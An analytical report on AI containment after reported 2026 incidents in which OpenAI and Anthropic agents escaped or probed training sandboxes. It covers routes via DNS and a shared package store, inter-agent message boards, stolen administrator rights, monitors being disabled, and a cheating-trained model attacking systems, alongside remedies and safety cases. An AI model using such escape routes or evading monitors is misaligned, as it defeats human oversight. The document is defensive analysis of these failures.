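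These measures did not prevent the incident of 20 September, when an agent got online through a misconfigured DNS service. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Its monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This detection is better evidence that the monitoring works than OpenAI's replay of the July incident, because the company could not have tuned the system to the September breach in advance.

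OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and described its new arrangements later that month in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Frontier models now train on a saved copy of the web, where they can still practise browsing and using applications. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved. Before the restart, the company had teams of agents attack the environment. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and hardware channels between agents, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors.

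In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded from the July incident that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI's strongest models now continuously test its defenses by trying to reach the internet, break out of their environments and communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The last test covers the contact between agents that OpenAI's earlier network controls did not cover.

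Changes to the models themselves are harder to confirm. In August, OpenAI was building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and expanding rewards for stopping safely when a task is impossible. Both address causes of the July incident. Whether they work will depend on how agents behave when a task is hard and an unfamiliar agent offers a way around it. The work on the security tax suggests that too much distrust would also interfere with ordinary delegation.

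### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic admitted on 31 August that its tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When an outside firm left the internet connection open, nothing else reliably stopped the models from using it.

By that date, Anthropic had moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and introduced monitoring that can block an action, end the task and alert a person. It had also searched transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke out of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, although models had exploited several configuration mistakes. Internal and external hacking tests were running again.

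Some high-risk training environments were also still on hold until staff could review them or install an updated monitor. Anthropic was still correcting the configuration mistakes and building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. It had also promised guidance for partners who use Mythos 5 without the usual hacking safeguards.

Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of rules. By default, a sandbox may connect only to the model's interface, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox. Before every evaluation, the tester checks this and confirms that the task is solvable. Prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that there is no access. This is consistent with an experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues,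 in which an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks that facts about the target had failed to stop.

The connection rule would also have prohibited a package store like OpenAI's. Testers would have to install the necessary packages beforehand, so agents in separate runs would have no store where they could leave notes. Anthropic wrote the rule to keep agents off the internet, but it also protects the boundary between agents. Asking testers to follow it does not show that they all do.

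Anthropic later went further by disabling live web access in its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

### Safety cases for containment

A list of measures does not show that a boundary is adequate. Safety-critical industries use safety cases for that purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

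OpenAI proposed using safety cases in guidelines it published on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling them an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, but not deployment. They recommend attack-testing every service a model can access during training and keeping transcripts that nobody can alter afterwards.

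Less than four weeks later, OpenAI said it was using safety cases to decide whether frontier training and evaluation could go ahead, with large-scale attack tests as part of the evidence. A full case of the kind it described in September would be difficult to complete so quickly, so the early ones probably fall short of that goal.

A hypothetical safety case for a group of agents might claim that agents in separate runs cannot exchange information, apart from a few bits through hardware. It would need an argument for each route:

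| Claim | Evidence for it | Condition that would end it |
|---|---|---|
| No service accepts writing from one run and shows it to another | The configuration, and tests in which pairs of agents try to exchange a secret | Someone adds or updates a service |
| Hardware channels are too slow to matter | Measured transfer rates between sandboxes on one machine | Longer runs, or a model that finds a faster method |
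| Staff will stop the group if a channel opens | Unannounced drills with a planted message | More agents than the drill covered |

If a trigger in the final column occurs, the argument no longer supports the claim, and work should pause until the operator has repaired the argument. This stops the operator from treating an old test as permanent approval.

Attack tests are limited evidence of containment because failing to find an escape route doesn't prove that none exists. OpenAI's October result also concerns containment and monitoring together. The agents were looking for an easy route that the monitors would miss, so a route the monitors could see would not count against the claim. OpenAI also uses its own models as attackers. A model with a misaligned goal of escaping might not report everything it found, so people and models from other developers should carry out some of the tests.

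### Whether better sandboxing is enough

Coder's chief executive argues in TechRadar that talk of escape is a distraction, because agents easily leave a badly built sandbox and a properly configured one would have changed the course of the July incident. OpenAI's account supports his argument, since it describes many containers sharing one credential, a package store that could contact the whole internet, and early warnings that had no effect. Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the store without patching a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks.

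Coder's chief executive said that OpenAI's sandbox was badly built. His verdict is plausible, but he could check only part of it because OpenAI's disclosures did not show him how it had separated processes or limited access to files. Coder also sells environments in which companies run coding agents, so it benefits if customers think containment depends on buying a better product.

Well-maintained sandboxes can fail too, as Dinaburg's tests showed. In attack tests, OpenAI found ways out of virtual machines that had been hardened for months. Coder's chief executive also wants plans for what follows an escape, with automatic shutdown first, then safety officers with the power to intervene, and outside auditors overseeing both. This puts him closer to OpenAI's position than his opening claim suggests.

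GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) gives a more precise diagnosis. Operators usually judge an allowlist entry by what data could leave through it. GitLab argues that each entry also gives the agent the reach of that destination if the agent can take it over. It recommends four changes:

1. Block functions of the package store that an installer never uses.
2. Let the store contact only the registries it serves.
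3. Watch the store for activity that does not look like installing packages.
4. Treat any service that untrusted code can contact as if it faced the public internet.

The first change would probably have stopped both the message boards and the theft of administrator rights, because an installer does not need to create files or directories. The second would have kept the agents off most of the internet even after they took control of the store. These are ordinary controls, which supports GitLab's conclusion that existing methods still work if operators write their lists more carefully. GitLab sells a platform for building and securing software, so it has a commercial reason to favour that conclusion.

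An allowlist covers only the connections its author thought of, which may not include DNS lookups or a processor's cache. GitLab's method greatly reduces the number of routes but doesn't establish that every route has been identified.

OpenAI argues that containment needs to be combined with monitoring and alignment, and its argument is most convincing for agents in everyday use. An agent in training can work with a saved copy of the web, but OpenAI's employees let models use the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems because their work requires it. A sandbox cannot block access that an agent needs for its job. TechCentral.ie reports that complete isolation is not currently feasible even in training, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

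An experiment by Anthropic suggests that better alignment training might reduce how often agents attack a boundary. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Another model simulated all the tool results, so behaviour in real systems could differ.

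OpenAI has an interest in this argument, because it shifts attention from the company's security mistakes to a problem that all developers share and allows the company to keep giving models wide access. Monitoring can also fail, as it did when agents disabled their monitors during coding work. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, accepts monitoring as one layer of defence but rejects it as a lasting answer for models that try to get around their restrictions. He thinks the underlying problem will grow if a developer just keeps patching each new escape. He is objecting to the use of monitoring in place of alignment, which is no reason to weaken the sandbox in the meantime.

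Green, a cryptographer who says he tries hard not to work on AI, describes himself as refereeing other people's arguments. He has no product at stake, but he also writes from outside the field. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green starts from the instructions that agents in separate sandboxes left for one another in a package cache. He then replaces the cache with email, Slack, WhatsApp and shared documents, and the isolated training runs with people's personal agents, which produces a system with the ingredients of a worm.

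Green's comparison shows a limit of better sandboxing. An operator can remove a package store from a test, but a personal agent is not much use if it cannot read or send messages. The comparison may overstate how easily instructions would spread, since OpenAI's agents ran mostly on one model and had similar tasks, while personal agents run on different models and have different tasks. In training and testing, though, most of the routes that agents used in July had known remedies, and operators should apply those before relying on a model's good behaviour.

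### What tighter isolation costs

The 2026 programmes were expensive. OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The attack tests before OpenAI's October announcement used hundreds of billions of tokens. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features.

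Cutting the connection completely would be harder. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting the data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the added safety would justify this burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's saved copy of the web is a compromise that keeps the browser but removes the live sites. It probably works better for reading than for tasks that need a reply from a real service.

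The effect of restricting communication between agents on their performance is harder to predict. Anthropic's research system outperformed a single agent even though its sub-agents could not coordinate with one another. When a task divides into independent parts, an operator can prevent sub-agents from communicating and still keep much of the benefit of using several. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained more from open communication, because each could build on what the others had found. An operator who wants similar progress on a hard, legitimate problem has to allow a similar channel, but can design it, record its traffic, and limit it to agents working on that problem.

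Operators also need a way to loosen boundaries when the evidence supports it. OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those safeguards. An operator could set the conditions in advance. For example, it might restore a shared package store only after its strongest available model had used up a fixed budget trying to pass a message through the store and failed, and it would repeat the test for each new model.
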